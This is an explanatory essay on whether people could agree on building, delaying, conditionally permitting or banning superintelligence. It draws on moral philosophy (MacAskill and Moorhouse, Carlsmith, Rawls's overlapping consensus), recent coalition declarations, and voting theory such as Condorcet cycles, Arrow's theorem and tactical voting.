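MacAskill once hoped that a long reflection would produce a goal everyone could support, but he has since co-written one of the fullest arguments against expecting this. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that most people with power are unlikely to both reach the correct moral view and act on it, even in a world that avoids extinction and keeps its options open.

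Everyone now values goods such as health, but health is useful for almost any purpose, so this agreement reveals little about people's final aims. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, will support the same hospitals as someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants. With far more powerful technology, each could pursue their own ideal much further. The hedonist's perfect life might be a state of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the other person might not consider a good life.

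People also face pressure to agree in public. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Agreement reached under pressure might not last if the pressure ended.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be near each other. If they keep going for 100 miles, even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, which may be the only reason people's moral views are still close today.

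Moral reflection has been described as an at least partly random walk through the space of possible moral views. In a purely random walk, the typical distance between two people who start with the same view grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 100 times as much reflection would leave them about ten times as far apart. If each step also included a slight pull towards a common point, as it would if better arguments tended to favour one view, the distance would eventually level off. The random-walk model is therefore a good reason not to infer future agreement from present agreement, but it doesn't show that there is no such pull.

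They are equally cautious about moral progress, because people judge the past by modern values and would see progress wherever history had led. Even real progress might not continue, because much of it came from mistreated groups who campaigned for themselves. Chickens and people who will never exist cannot do this, and developers could design digital minds that never object to servitude.

Their main argument depends on whether there are moral facts. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If realism is correct, reflection could bring people to the same beliefs, but the true morality might seem alien to them and require things they don't want to do. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs are enough to motivate people. If these beliefs are enough, people may avoid learning what they ought to do, as some already avoid lectures about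 giving to charity. Otherwise, people may accept what they ought to do and carry on as before.

More wealth might not change this. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income, though they could give far more without touching their capital.

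Anti-realists think there are no moral facts of this kind. On the version that Moorhouse and MacAskill examine most closely, what is good depends on what a person would want, perhaps after idealised reflection. People could then all reason without error and still disagree, because ethics contains what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "free parameters". These are questions that logic and factual knowledge leave open, so each person can answer them differently.

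Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who believe that the best world contains the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain, and still disagree about which experiences are the most pleasant and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. One might want to fill the galaxy with tiny minds in simple contentment, and the other with fewer, larger minds capable of richer enjoyment. Even if they knew everything about how both kinds of mind work, they could rank them differently. If the first gets their way, the second will think that humanity has wasted most of what the galaxy could have offered.

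Being human would not be enough to make people alike in all these respects, so Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt the common view that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs. They think it more likely that almost nobody would converge, or that something in the world itself, such as the strength of the arguments, would lead many kinds of mind to the same views.

### One person, several ideal selves

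The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that idealised reflection may not give even one person a single answer. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, which is made of intricate patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors. It says the appeal is a bit like happiness, but that the patterns are probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies. He can't tell whether his idealised self has seen something precious he is missing or has gone badly wrong.

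The moral views people reach may also depend on what they encounter while reflecting. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who reads it and becomes an egoist will be glad of the change, while one who avoids it will be glad to have remained an altruist. Someone has to decide whether the ideal process of reflection includes reading the novel.

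Carlsmith finds no satisfactory way to choose how a person should reflect. Full information does not settle how to weigh an intuition against a simple theory. The person's present preferences about how to reflect may conflict, and the person may come to regret them. Relying on the preferences of an idealised self is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. Brainwashing could also pass the test of later approval, since its victims may approve of it afterwards. An assembly that wanted to follow humanity's idealised opinion would face the same problem, and its choice of method might determine the answer.

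Realists can reply that the right method is whichever one best finds the truth. The philosopher David Enoch points out that checking a watch's batteries makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If moral truths also do not depend on people's reactions, a reader of the novel has either learned something or made a mistake, and the conflicting ideal selves cannot all be right. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, Enoch also stresses that realism requires only that some moral truths be objective. A realist can therefore expect ideal reasoners to agree that torture is wrong while still ranking pleasures differently.

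Derek Parfit gave realists further reason to hope for convergence. He argued that the best versions of three rival traditions in ethics agree on which acts are right and wrong. Critics answer that the traditions would still disagree about why, which is a serious problem for a theory of ethics but less so for a policy. The greater difficulty is that nobody can yet check whether a method of reflection leads to the moral truth. The realist reply explains how minds could converge, but it gives an assembly no way to tell whether they had converged on the truth or on a shared mistake.

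### How much agreement a verdict would need

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what it would take to reach a nearly ideal future, which they consider a very narrow target. A verdict on superintelligence needs agreement on only one policy. Two utilitarians may never agree about how to fill a galaxy, but both could support a ten-year delay that made extinction less likely, because neither gets anything they want if humanity dies out. Most of the free parameters in their moral views don't affect that choice.

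A few moral disagreements remain even when people agree on the facts, and a simplified example shows when they matter. Suppose everyone agrees, after reflection, that superintelligence built today would either kill everyone or end death, and that ten more years of work would remove the danger. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 600 million would die during the delay. Ana counts only the eight billion people now alive, so she should prefer the delay if the risk of extinction is above 7.5% (600 million divided by eight billion). Ben also counts 100 billion people who might be born later, so he should prefer it if the risk is above about 0.6% (600 million divided by 108 billion). They would disagree about the delay only if the risk were between those two figures.

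Ana and Ben would both wait if the risk were 20%, the worried forecasters' median for this century, and both would build if it were 0.12%, the sceptics' median. They would disagree only if the risk were between 0.6% and 7.5%, so learning the facts could lead them to the same decision without changing their values. But the range over which they disagree widens as their values move further apart. If Ben counted a trillion future people, his limit would fall to about 0.06%, and he would wait even at the sceptics' figure, while Ana would build.

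Some people would reject this arithmetic, such as those who object to superintelligence on grounds of human dignity and those who welcome AI as humanity's successor. Reflection could bring them to the same policy only by changing what they value.

The four options also need different amounts of agreement. To support a delay, people need only think that the present danger is too high. To support conditional permission, they must also agree on how much risk is acceptable, and Ana would accept more than ten times as much as Ben. A permanent ban would mean forgoing superintelligence even if it became perfectly safe, so people would have to agree about what it could add to human life, including many of the disputed questions about pleasure, ageing and purpose that a delay lets them avoid.

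Yudkowsky built a similar asymmetry into his design. His AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and least of all to rule out a small part of the possible future. By that standard, a short halt would need little agreement, while a permanent ban would need far more because it rules out every future that contains superintelligence. The rule is not neutral, however, and a patient who expects to die during the halt could reasonably object to it. Yudkowsky had doubts about it before he finished the essay, because requiring wide agreement for every large change can make a bad arrangement hard to replace.

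### Whether people would accept the answer

Even if everyone's idealised selves chose the same policy, a verdict would have to bind people as they are. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would dismiss the whole exercise as senseless, assume that reflection would leave their views unchanged, or find their idealised selves unpleasantly alien. They give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You would probably still buy it even if you suspected that, after countless years of thought, you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger.

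Hearing the arguments might not help much. A conclusion that takes a million years to reach may be impossible to explain in an afternoon, and Moorhouse and MacAskill liken the task to persuading a Sumerian priest of the importance of online privacy. People can also choose whose arguments they hear. Politicians appoint advisers who share their outlook, and usually ask them how to pursue it rather than whether it is mistaken. Voters might use AI advisers in the same way.

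Yudkowsky thinks humans should not overrule each other on such grounds. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests. By this rule, a government could not build or ban superintelligence against the majority's will by arguing that wiser voters would have approved. It could correct only mistakes that people would readily admit. For example, a voter might oppose a ban because she thinks it would shut down the program that reads her hospital scans. If she learns that the ban would leave tool AI alone, she can change her mind without anyone having to speak for her idealised self.

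People could get around the problem by accepting a method before they know its result. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree to let experiments decide, though it acknowledges that such an agreement is easier to reach while the answer is unknown. A deliberation about superintelligence would lack that advantage if participants could guess which result a method would favor. People who believe that their faith forbids building a superior being would have little reason to accept a method that might lead them to abandon that faith.

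Yudkowsky also allows for the result to be rejected. He considers appointing one person as a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome his AI had predicted and answer only yes or no. Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard, in case most of humanity wanted, on reflection, a world where people could own artificial minds as slaves. The idealised selves of the project's contributors could reject that result. The AI would then try again, leaving out the parts of people's thinking that would, given unchecked power, ignore everyone else's welfare. If the contributors' idealised selves rejected the second result too, the AI would shut down.

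A veto like this can also block moral improvement. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans from 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled at interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. A Last Judge from 1800 could have vetoed that future in good faith. People today would be in the same position if a long reflection recommended something about superintelligence that appalled them, because they could not tell from their horror alone whether the reflection or their own moral view was mistaken.

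## Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

People can agree on a rule without agreeing on morality. A Catholic and an atheist can both support a ban on torture without settling whether God exists. If the same is true of superintelligence, humanity could reach a verdict on building it without first agreeing on morality, which might never happen even after very long reflection.

### Rawls's overlapping consensus

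In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the American political philosopher John Rawls (1987) explains how this kind of agreement could hold a country together. He starts from the fact that free people go on disagreeing about religion and the purpose of life, and that only an oppressive state could make them stop. He therefore looks for principles that people with opposing worldviews could each support for reasons from their own worldview. He calls agreement on such principles an overlapping consensus.

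His model case has three parties, one of whom holds a religious faith that teaches toleration. Another follows a philosophy like that of Kant or John Stuart Mill, which values freedom as part of a good life. The third has no complete philosophy, but thinks that the values behind fair political institutions normally outweigh any that conflict with them. All three support the same basic liberties, but they agree only about how a society's main institutions should work. *Political Liberalism* (Rawls, 2005), the expanded edition of his later book, describes a society united by a shared conception of political justice, though its members still differ in their basic moral beliefs.

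Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, or truce. Two rival states may keep a treaty because neither would gain by breaking it, but each is ready to abandon it if that changes. His test is whether the parties would go on supporting the rule if one of them became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed it. Both thought rulers should suppress heresy, and they tolerated each other only when neither could win.

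People who accept a policy only as a truce can come to support it on principle. Europeans first accepted toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil war, and over generations many came to value it for its own sake. Rawls thinks this can happen because most people hold their worldviews loosely. If they come to value an institution and later notice that it conflicts with their doctrine, they may well adjust the doctrine.

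### Which reasons count

Agreeing on principles doesn't settle how people should argue about applying them. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) proposes that judges, officials and candidates for office should argue about fundamental political questions using reasons they think other free and equal citizens could reasonably accept. This standard, which he calls public reason, excludes reasons that others can understand but could not accept as equals. For example, the theologian Michael Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake, but Calvin had no reason to offer that Servetus could have accepted.

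Ordinary citizens should judge proposals as if they were legislators bound by the same standard. The duty is moral rather than legal, and it does not apply to discussion in churches, universities or the press.

Much of the debate about superintelligence already meets this standard. An official can appeal to public health or to citizens' power to govern themselves. Rawls assumes that a political society is meant to continue indefinitely, so its survival is a public reason too. An official would not be giving a public reason by arguing that superintelligence would be a worthier successor to humanity, or that we should fill the galaxy with as much pleasure as possible.

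### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has described a more modest kind of agreement, which he calls incompletely theorised. Rawls asks people to agree on fairly abstract principles, but Sunstein pointed out in the 1990s that people who disagree about principles can often agree on a particular case. Some people want to protect an endangered species because they think humans owe something to nature, while others want to keep an ecosystem stable or hope the species will yield a medicine. They can pass the same law without agreeing on the reasons for it. This also spares the losers in a dispute from hearing that their deepest beliefs are wrong. Rawls allows for something similar when he accepts that citizens may be unable to explain their agreement fully.

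The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the best-known global example. In 1947 UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, asked thinkers from many traditions about the basis of human rights. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain later reported that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, provided nobody asked them why. The delegates who wrote the Declaration avoided the question too. Brazil wanted the text to state that God created human beings in his image, and an early draft traced reason and conscience to "nature". The Chinese delegate, Peng Chun Chang, argued for leaving such claims out, and the final version contains neither. Forty-eight states voted for it in December 1948 and none voted against, while six communist states, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained. Most of Africa and much of Asia had no vote because they were still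 under colonial rule.

A rule about superintelligence could work the same way. Scher and colleagues propose a numerical limit on the computation used to train a model, and legislators could vote for it whether they feared extinction, unemployment or idolatry.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Campaigners have already tried to write a text of this kind. On 26–28 January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Statement on Superintelligence three months earlier, brought together about 90 political, religious and community leaders at a hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked in. The institute's event page lists participants from the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation. The organisers invited nobody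 from the AI industry because they had found that companies tend to dominate such meetings.

The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles that the Future of Life Institute published in March. It includes the same ban as the Statement on Superintelligence and the same two conditions for lifting it. Other principles cover off-switches, chatbots that exploit children, monopolies and the legal liability of AI companies. Nguyen reports that 94% of those present approved even the least popular principle. That figure measures agreement among critics of the industry, and it would probably have been lower if the organisers had invited people who want to build superintelligence.

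The supporters reached this agreement for very different reasons. In Hardin (2026), *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley of a "transhumanist project" to replace people and their families. Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America objects to the unfair distribution of wealth. The teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, who helped to draft the text, saw it as a way for political opponents to pressure lawmakers together. In *Keep the Future Human*, Richardson, who took part, describes discussions that based human dignity on vulnerability, love and community as well as reason.

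The document's layout helps separate these reasons from the rules. Only the Future of Life Institute signed the preamble, which condemns a "race to replace" humans. The other signatories endorse just the principles, and they "agree with the spirit" of these, so a signatory can still dislike the wording of any one of them.

The text leaves several large disputes open:

- **How the ban could end.** As with the Statement, nobody has the job of certifying that the two conditions have been met. It is also unclear whether "public" means Americans or everyone.
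- **Whether the ban could end at all.** Another principle demands that humans be able to "understand, guide, proscribe, and override" AI systems, and has no expiry condition. If nobody could understand a mind far beyond their own, that principle would forbid superintelligence permanently, even after scientists had agreed that it was safe.
- **Who gets the gains.** The signatories want prosperity "shared broadly", which a socialist might achieve through public ownership and a conservative through higher wages. They do not mention sharing between countries.
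- **Who decides.** Major transitions "require democratic support", but the text does not name an electorate.

By Rawls's test, some of the signatories have probably agreed only to a truce. A person who opposes superintelligence only because technology companies would own it might change sides if a government they trusted took over the project, while someone who thinks no human institution should create a superior mind would not.

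A related campaign shows how fragile such coalitions can be. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes a group called Humans First, which met in a New York church hall in March 2026 with organisers from the Trump movement and the left. A month later it became a conservatives-only organisation. Its new leader, Amy Kremer, said the two sides worked in completely different ways and did not even share a vocabulary. In May, the group published a letter from more than 60 Trump loyalists calling for the government to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. The conservatives still wanted regulation after the split, which is roughly what we would expect from an overlapping consensus, since it depends on each side's own reasons for a policy and not on whether the sides get along.

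### Whether "not yet" is easier to agree on than "build"

The coalition in New Orleans suggests that it is easier to agree to delay superintelligence than to agree to build it. Each person needs only one objection to say "not yet", and it can differ from everyone else's. People who want to build superintelligence seem to need to agree on what it is for, who controls it and who receives the benefits.

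Part of this asymmetry comes from how the question is worded. Suppose three groups of equal size all want superintelligence, but one trusts only private companies to build it, another only its own government, and the third only an international body. Each would rather wait than see a rival plan go ahead. Everyone would tell a pollster that humanity should build rather than wait, but two thirds would choose waiting over any one of these plans.

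Supporters of waiting divide just as easily once they have to decide how long to wait, how much computing power to forbid, who may inspect laboratories and what to do to a country that cheats. A fair comparison would set the bare idea of building against the bare idea of waiting, or a full plan for one against a full plan for the other. The Declaration's signatories have endorsed something close to the bare idea of waiting, which is unsurprisingly easier than agreeing on a plan to build.

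Disagreements about ownership and distribution matter more to a decision to build superintelligence than to a decision to wait. If the world waits, people can keep arguing about these questions, whereas building would settle many of them in favour of whoever controls the result. People who disagree can therefore accept a delay without permanently conceding anything to each other, although waiting also does some irreversible harm.

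Waiting may be easier than building to justify to people with different values, but it is harder to carry out. A single capable developer could build superintelligence without any agreement on its purpose, whereas a halt works only if every capable developer complies.

### Hopes for medicine and growth

People can also form an overlapping consensus to do something. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox and donated vaccine, and the United States supplied money and staff. By 1980 the disease was gone. Neither side had to accept the other's ideology. Almost every worldview contains some reason to heal the sick, so the hope that superintelligence would cure diseases is a promising basis for a consensus to build it.

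One difficulty is that eradicating smallpox gave no country power over the rest, while superintelligence might give one country that power. Another is that people may expect tool AI to deliver the cures. Richardson reports that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, opened the New Orleans meeting by praising AI's potential in cancer treatment and drug development. He also reports that participants cited AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, as a public benefit. Shared hopes for medicine would support building superintelligence only if tool AI turned out to be too slow or too weak, a factual question that research could help answer.

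Growth is a weaker basis because people care who gets it. Rawls argues in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that no people will accept losses merely because other peoples gain more. A forecast that superintelligence would make the world ten times richer would not satisfy a country that expected its own labor and exports to become worthless. A consensus to build would need credible guarantees for each country.

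### Whether the idea works between countries

Rawls drew his principles from ideas that citizens of a democracy already share, such as the idea that they are free and equal. Critics can object that the world has no such common political culture. The Pro-Human AI Declaration is weak evidence against this objection because most of its signatories are American. However, 22 countries issued their own declaration on human control of AI in 2026.

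Rawls replies that countries can share a narrower set of principles, mostly taken from existing international law, without all becoming liberal democracies. He includes "decent" peoples, which are not aggressive, respect basic human rights, consult their members, and hear dissent. His example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country where not everyone has equal political rights. A liberal country may support human rights because it sees people as free and equal citizens, while Kazanistan can support them because people need them to fulfil their duties as members of their communities. Rawls answers the charge that this scheme is Western by saying that it asks other societies only for what they could accept as equals, and that no people could dismiss equality between peoples as a Western idea.

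This is a good reply for a treaty on superintelligence, which would require much less agreement than a shared theory of justice. Its weakness is that the countries able to build superintelligence may not all be liberal or decent. It is debatable whether China's government allows enough dissent to qualify, and a halt that left China out would not last. States that do not accept the principles could still join a truce, but inspections would then have to keep them compliant, as shared conviction does in Rawls's consensus. Rawls also concedes that no argument is certain to persuade everyone. Peoples with opposed aims that they will not compromise may reach an impasse, as happened before the American Civil War.

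### Religious reasons

Under Rawls's idea of public reason, people who object to superintelligence on religious grounds may bring their faith into political debate at any time, provided that they or their allies eventually add public reasons sufficient to support the same policy. He thinks the abolitionists and the civil rights movement met this condition, since their religious arguments supported constitutional values. A senator could therefore call superintelligence a false god and go on to argue that it would end self-government. Rawls treats secular philosophies the same way, so a utilitarian senator would also have to add public reasons.

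The rule still affects the four options unequally. The danger of extinction is a public reason for a delay or a conditional permission, but not for banning a superintelligence that everyone agrees is safe. Supporters of that ban would need to turn their ideas about human dignity into a political argument, perhaps that people who leave every important decision to a machine are no longer citizens in any real sense. Someone whose only objection is that God forbids building a superintelligence has no public reason to offer, and may see little reason to accept a procedure that sets that belief aside.

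### Agreements too vague to bind

A text that people can support for many reasons may be too vague to oblige any of them to do anything. Hardin reports that 83% of Americans polled on the Declaration's principles agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. In the institute's February poll, 69% supported the specific ban on superintelligence. Support would presumably fall further if the question mentioned inspectors and chip limits.

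Rawls thought that an agreement on principles was worthless unless people also agreed on how to weigh evidence and decide whether the principles had been met. For this he would rely on common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings. Findings about the risk from superintelligence are controversial, and the forecasters who argued about it for eight weeks barely changed their views. If both sides accept the condition of a "broad scientific consensus" but recognise different experts, they will still disagree later about whether it has been met.

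Defenders of vague texts can point to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a nonbinding text from 1948 that gave later negotiators something to build on. The UN adopted two binding human rights covenants in 1966, and they came into force in 1976, 28 years after the Declaration. At the current pace of AI development, superintelligence could arrive long before a similar process finished.

Even a firm overlapping consensus would leave some policy questions open. Rawls expected citizens who agreed on the principles of justice to keep disagreeing about policies such as the use of nuclear weapons, and the choice among the four options may be a question of that kind. When public reason doesn't settle a question, he wants citizens to vote for what they sincerely think most reasonable and to accept the result as legitimate law. That works in a country whose citizens already recognise majority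 rule. The world has no electorate with an accepted voting rule, and with four options, the choice of rule could determine which one wins.

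## How votes among build, delay, conditional and never can fail

Suppose every adult in the world could vote on superintelligence and had promised to accept the result. Leave the conditional option aside for the moment, and imagine that voters fall into three groups:

- 40% rank build first, then delay, then never. They want the benefits soon, but would rather wait for them than lose them.
- 35% rank delay first, then never, then build. They think the present danger is too great.
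- 25% rank never first, then build, then delay. They oppose superintelligence, but they think a delay only helps secret programmes, so they would rather developers built it now in the open.

These shares are invented. Pollsters have asked people for a first choice or had them rate one policy at a time, so nobody knows how common each full ranking is.

If voters compare the options in pairs, build beats delay by 65% to 35%, delay beats never by 75% to 25%, and never beats build by 60% to 40%. The result is a majority cycle, even though every voter's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. This electorate has no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other in a direct vote.

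### Who sets the order

An assembly could vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third. Any of the three can win this way:

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay beats never, 75–25 | Build beats delay, 65–35 | Build |
| Never beats build, 60–40 | Delay beats never, 75–25 | Delay |
| Build beats delay, 65–35 | Never beats build, 60–40 | Never |

The chair can get any result by holding the preferred option back until the second vote. This power is called agenda control.

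Voters who see what the chair is doing can vote tactically. When the first vote is between delay and never, the 35% can predict that delay would go on to lose to build, the option they like least. If they vote for never instead, it wins the first vote by 60% to 40% and then beats build by the same margin. But if everyone votes tactically, each option still wins under one of the three orders, so a chair who expects this can still get the outcome they want by choosing a different order. Tyson argues similarly in *Parliamentary Brexit endgame* that if British MPs' preferences formed a cycle, control of procedure would bring substantial power and the legal default would have an advantage.

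Putting all three options on one ballot stops the chair from choosing the order of votes, but the result depends on how officials count the ballots. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins, build wins with 40%, even though 60% would rather never build superintelligence than build it. Build also wins a run-off between the top two. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. For every 100 voters, delay wins with 110 points, against 105 for build and 85 for never.

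### Adding the conditional option

Suppose the ballot also offers conditional permission, with inspections like those in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. This option could plausibly be everyone's second choice. The 40% prefer it to a fixed delay because developers could start as soon as they met the conditions. The 35% prefer it to a permanent ban, and the 25% prefer it to building now because inspectors would look for secret programmes.

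Conditional permission then beats build by 60% to 40%, delay by 65% to 35% and never by 75% to 25%. The other three options still form a cycle, but this no longer matters because conditional permission is now the Condorcet winner. The Borda count would choose it easily. Plurality voting would give it no votes because it is nobody's first choice, and build would win as before.

This result depends on whether the 25% trust the inspectors. If they all decide that secret programmes would survive a conditional halt too, they will rank build above conditional permission. Build then beats conditional permission by 65% to 35%, conditional permission beats never, and never beats build, so there is again no Condorcet winner. Build beats conditional permission once more than two fifths of this group, or 10% of all voters, switch. Evidence about whether inspections work could therefore determine whether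 the electorate has a majority choice.

### Arrow's theorem

It is natural to look for a better voting rule. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet a short list of apparently modest demands. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version. If a finite group of people must rank more than two options, no method of turning their individual rankings into a collective ranking satisfies all five of these conditions:

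1. Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a complete and consistent ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.
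5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Voting on pairs of options meets every condition except the second. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but it violates the fifth condition. Suppose the 25% become more favourable to superintelligence and now rank build first, never second and delay last. Nobody has changed whether they prefer build or delay, yet build's score rises from 105 to 130 and overtakes delay's 110.

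Arrow proved that no voting method can meet his fairness conditions for every possible set of rankings, but many actual sets cause no trouble. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he took the theorem to show that there is no coherent "will of the people" for a vote to discover. A group can also still reach a decision, because plurality voting nearly always produces a winner and people can agree to accept the result despite the method's faults.

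Majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions when there are only two options. But someone would have to choose the two options for a world referendum, and in the three-option example that choice determines the result, because build beats delay but loses to never.

Some people would give up one of the conditions. Even respect for unanimity is questionable when people agree for incompatible reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Two governments might both want to race to build superintelligence because each overestimates its chance of winning, and their agreement would be poor evidence that racing is the better policy.

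Relaxing the second condition helps less. In 1969, the American philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if a method keeps strict preferences consistent but lets ties be inconsistent, and meets Arrow's other conditions, it gives control to a group whose members can each block a change.

A more promising approach is to ask voters for more than a ranking. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki propose that voters grade every option, with grades such as "good" or "poor", and that the option with the highest median grade should win. This works only if a grade means the same thing to everyone, which is hard to ensure across dozens of languages. Yudkowsky's proposal goes further by weighing how strongly people feel. Arrow excluded such information because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's.

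### Tactical voting

A second theorem concerns honesty. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no significant voting system without an element of chance can rule out tactical voting, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved a matching result in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that no method of choosing a winner from voters' rankings satisfies all of the following:

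1. Universal domain: it works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. Non-dictatorship: no single voter is sure to get their favourite among the possible winners every time.
3. Range: at least three different options could win.
4. Resoluteness: it always picks exactly one winner.
5. Strategy-proofness: no voter can ever get a result they like better by submitting a false ranking.

In the three-option example, the 35% could stop build from winning a plurality vote by voting for never. Under the Borda count, delay would win, but the 25% prefer build to delay. If just over a fifth of them falsely ranked build first, build would win instead.

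Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees, who study voting theory, see little wrong with the first kind of tactic, because those voters support a compromise they prefer to the likely winner. The second kind is more troubling, since people who want superintelligence never to exist would be recorded as its keenest supporters. Anyone who later cited the vote as evidence of what humanity wanted would be misled.

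The theorem doesn't show that tactical voting is common or that it usually works. To vote tactically, a person needs to know roughly how everyone else will vote, and one vote among billions will almost never change the result. Governments in an international assembly could do it much more easily, because there are fewer than 200 of them and they often know each other's plans. If officials drew one ballot at random and followed it, everyone would do best by voting honestly. But few people would accept such a lottery, which in the example would carry a 40% chance of building superintelligence and a 25% chance of banning it forever.

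### Whether the options lie on one line

Cycles cannot occur if voters' preferences have enough structure. Suppose people are choosing a tax rate, and each has a favourite and likes other rates less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called single-peaked. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that if an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting produces no cycles. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. In 1980 Hervé Moulin showed that choosing the median voter's favourite also gives nobody a reason to vote tactically if preferences are single-peaked.

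The obvious way to order the policies is from least to most restrictive: build, delay, never. The 40% and the 35% fit this order, but the 25% don't, because they rank delay, the middle option, last. No other order fits all three groups, because the 35% rank build last and the 40% rank never last. If the 25% ranked delay second instead, the median voter would favour delay, which would beat build by 60% to 40% and never by 75% to 25%.

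Conditional permission is harder to rank by strictness because the wait depends on when the condition is met. It would be stricter than any delay if the condition were never met, but less strict than a fifty-year delay if scientists met it in five years. Voters who expect different waits could therefore rank the two options in opposite orders.

If the four options did lie on one line, the median would be informative. Based on Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, the median American would support conditional permission, though only about a third of respondents chose it. The poll didn't offer a fixed delay, which some of that third might have chosen instead.

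People break the pattern when they think a half-measure is worse than either extreme. A nationalist who fears secret programmes might want to build now but prefer a permanent ban to a delay that lets a rival catch up. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a halt that ends when a safety test is passed, but rank a fixed delay below building now, because people would die during the delay and it would end on schedule even if the danger remained. Neither view is confused, so better education would not necessarily change it.

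### What deliberation does to the pattern

Discussion might reduce the risk of a cycle even if people still disagree about policy. They would only need to agree on what the choice is about, such as how much safety to trade for speed, and rank the options accordingly. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea with data from nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the future of the British monarchy, and whether Australia should become a republic.

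Each issue's score is the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along any one line. A score of 1 means everyone fits the same line. With three options and no ties, the score cannot fall below two thirds, so the 0.75 in the 40/35/25 example is fairly low.

After deliberation, the score rose by 0.101 on average. It rose by 0.141 on issues that had received little public attention and by 0.116 on those with moderate attention, but fell by 0.006 on the three most prominent issues. The largest gain, from 0.515 to 0.803, came when residents of the New Haven area discussed sharing property-tax revenue between towns. Those options had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

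The score rose by an average of 0.147 among participants who knew more by the end and by 0.052 among those who knew less. On the prominent issues, it rose by 0.081 in the first group and fell by 0.106 in the second. This suggests that learning contributed to the effect, though participants were not randomly assigned to learn more. Agreement about the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues.

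A rise of 0.141 in the 40/35/25 example would mean that voters from the 25% group, making up about 14% of the electorate, had moved delay above build. Build would still beat delay, by roughly 51% to 49%, and the cycle would remain. Superintelligence is now a prominent issue, at least in the United States, so the smaller effect may be the better guide. Learning more could even increase the number of voters who break the pattern, if the briefings persuaded people that secret programmes were a serious threat.

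### How often cycles happen

Cycles seem to be rare in elections. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which voters had rated the parties or candidates. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair of options. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had one, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters.

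If every voter picked a ranking at random, a large electorate would fail to produce a Condorcet winner only about 9% of the time with three options and 18% with four. Real voters are less random, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small departures from randomness can make cycles much less likely.

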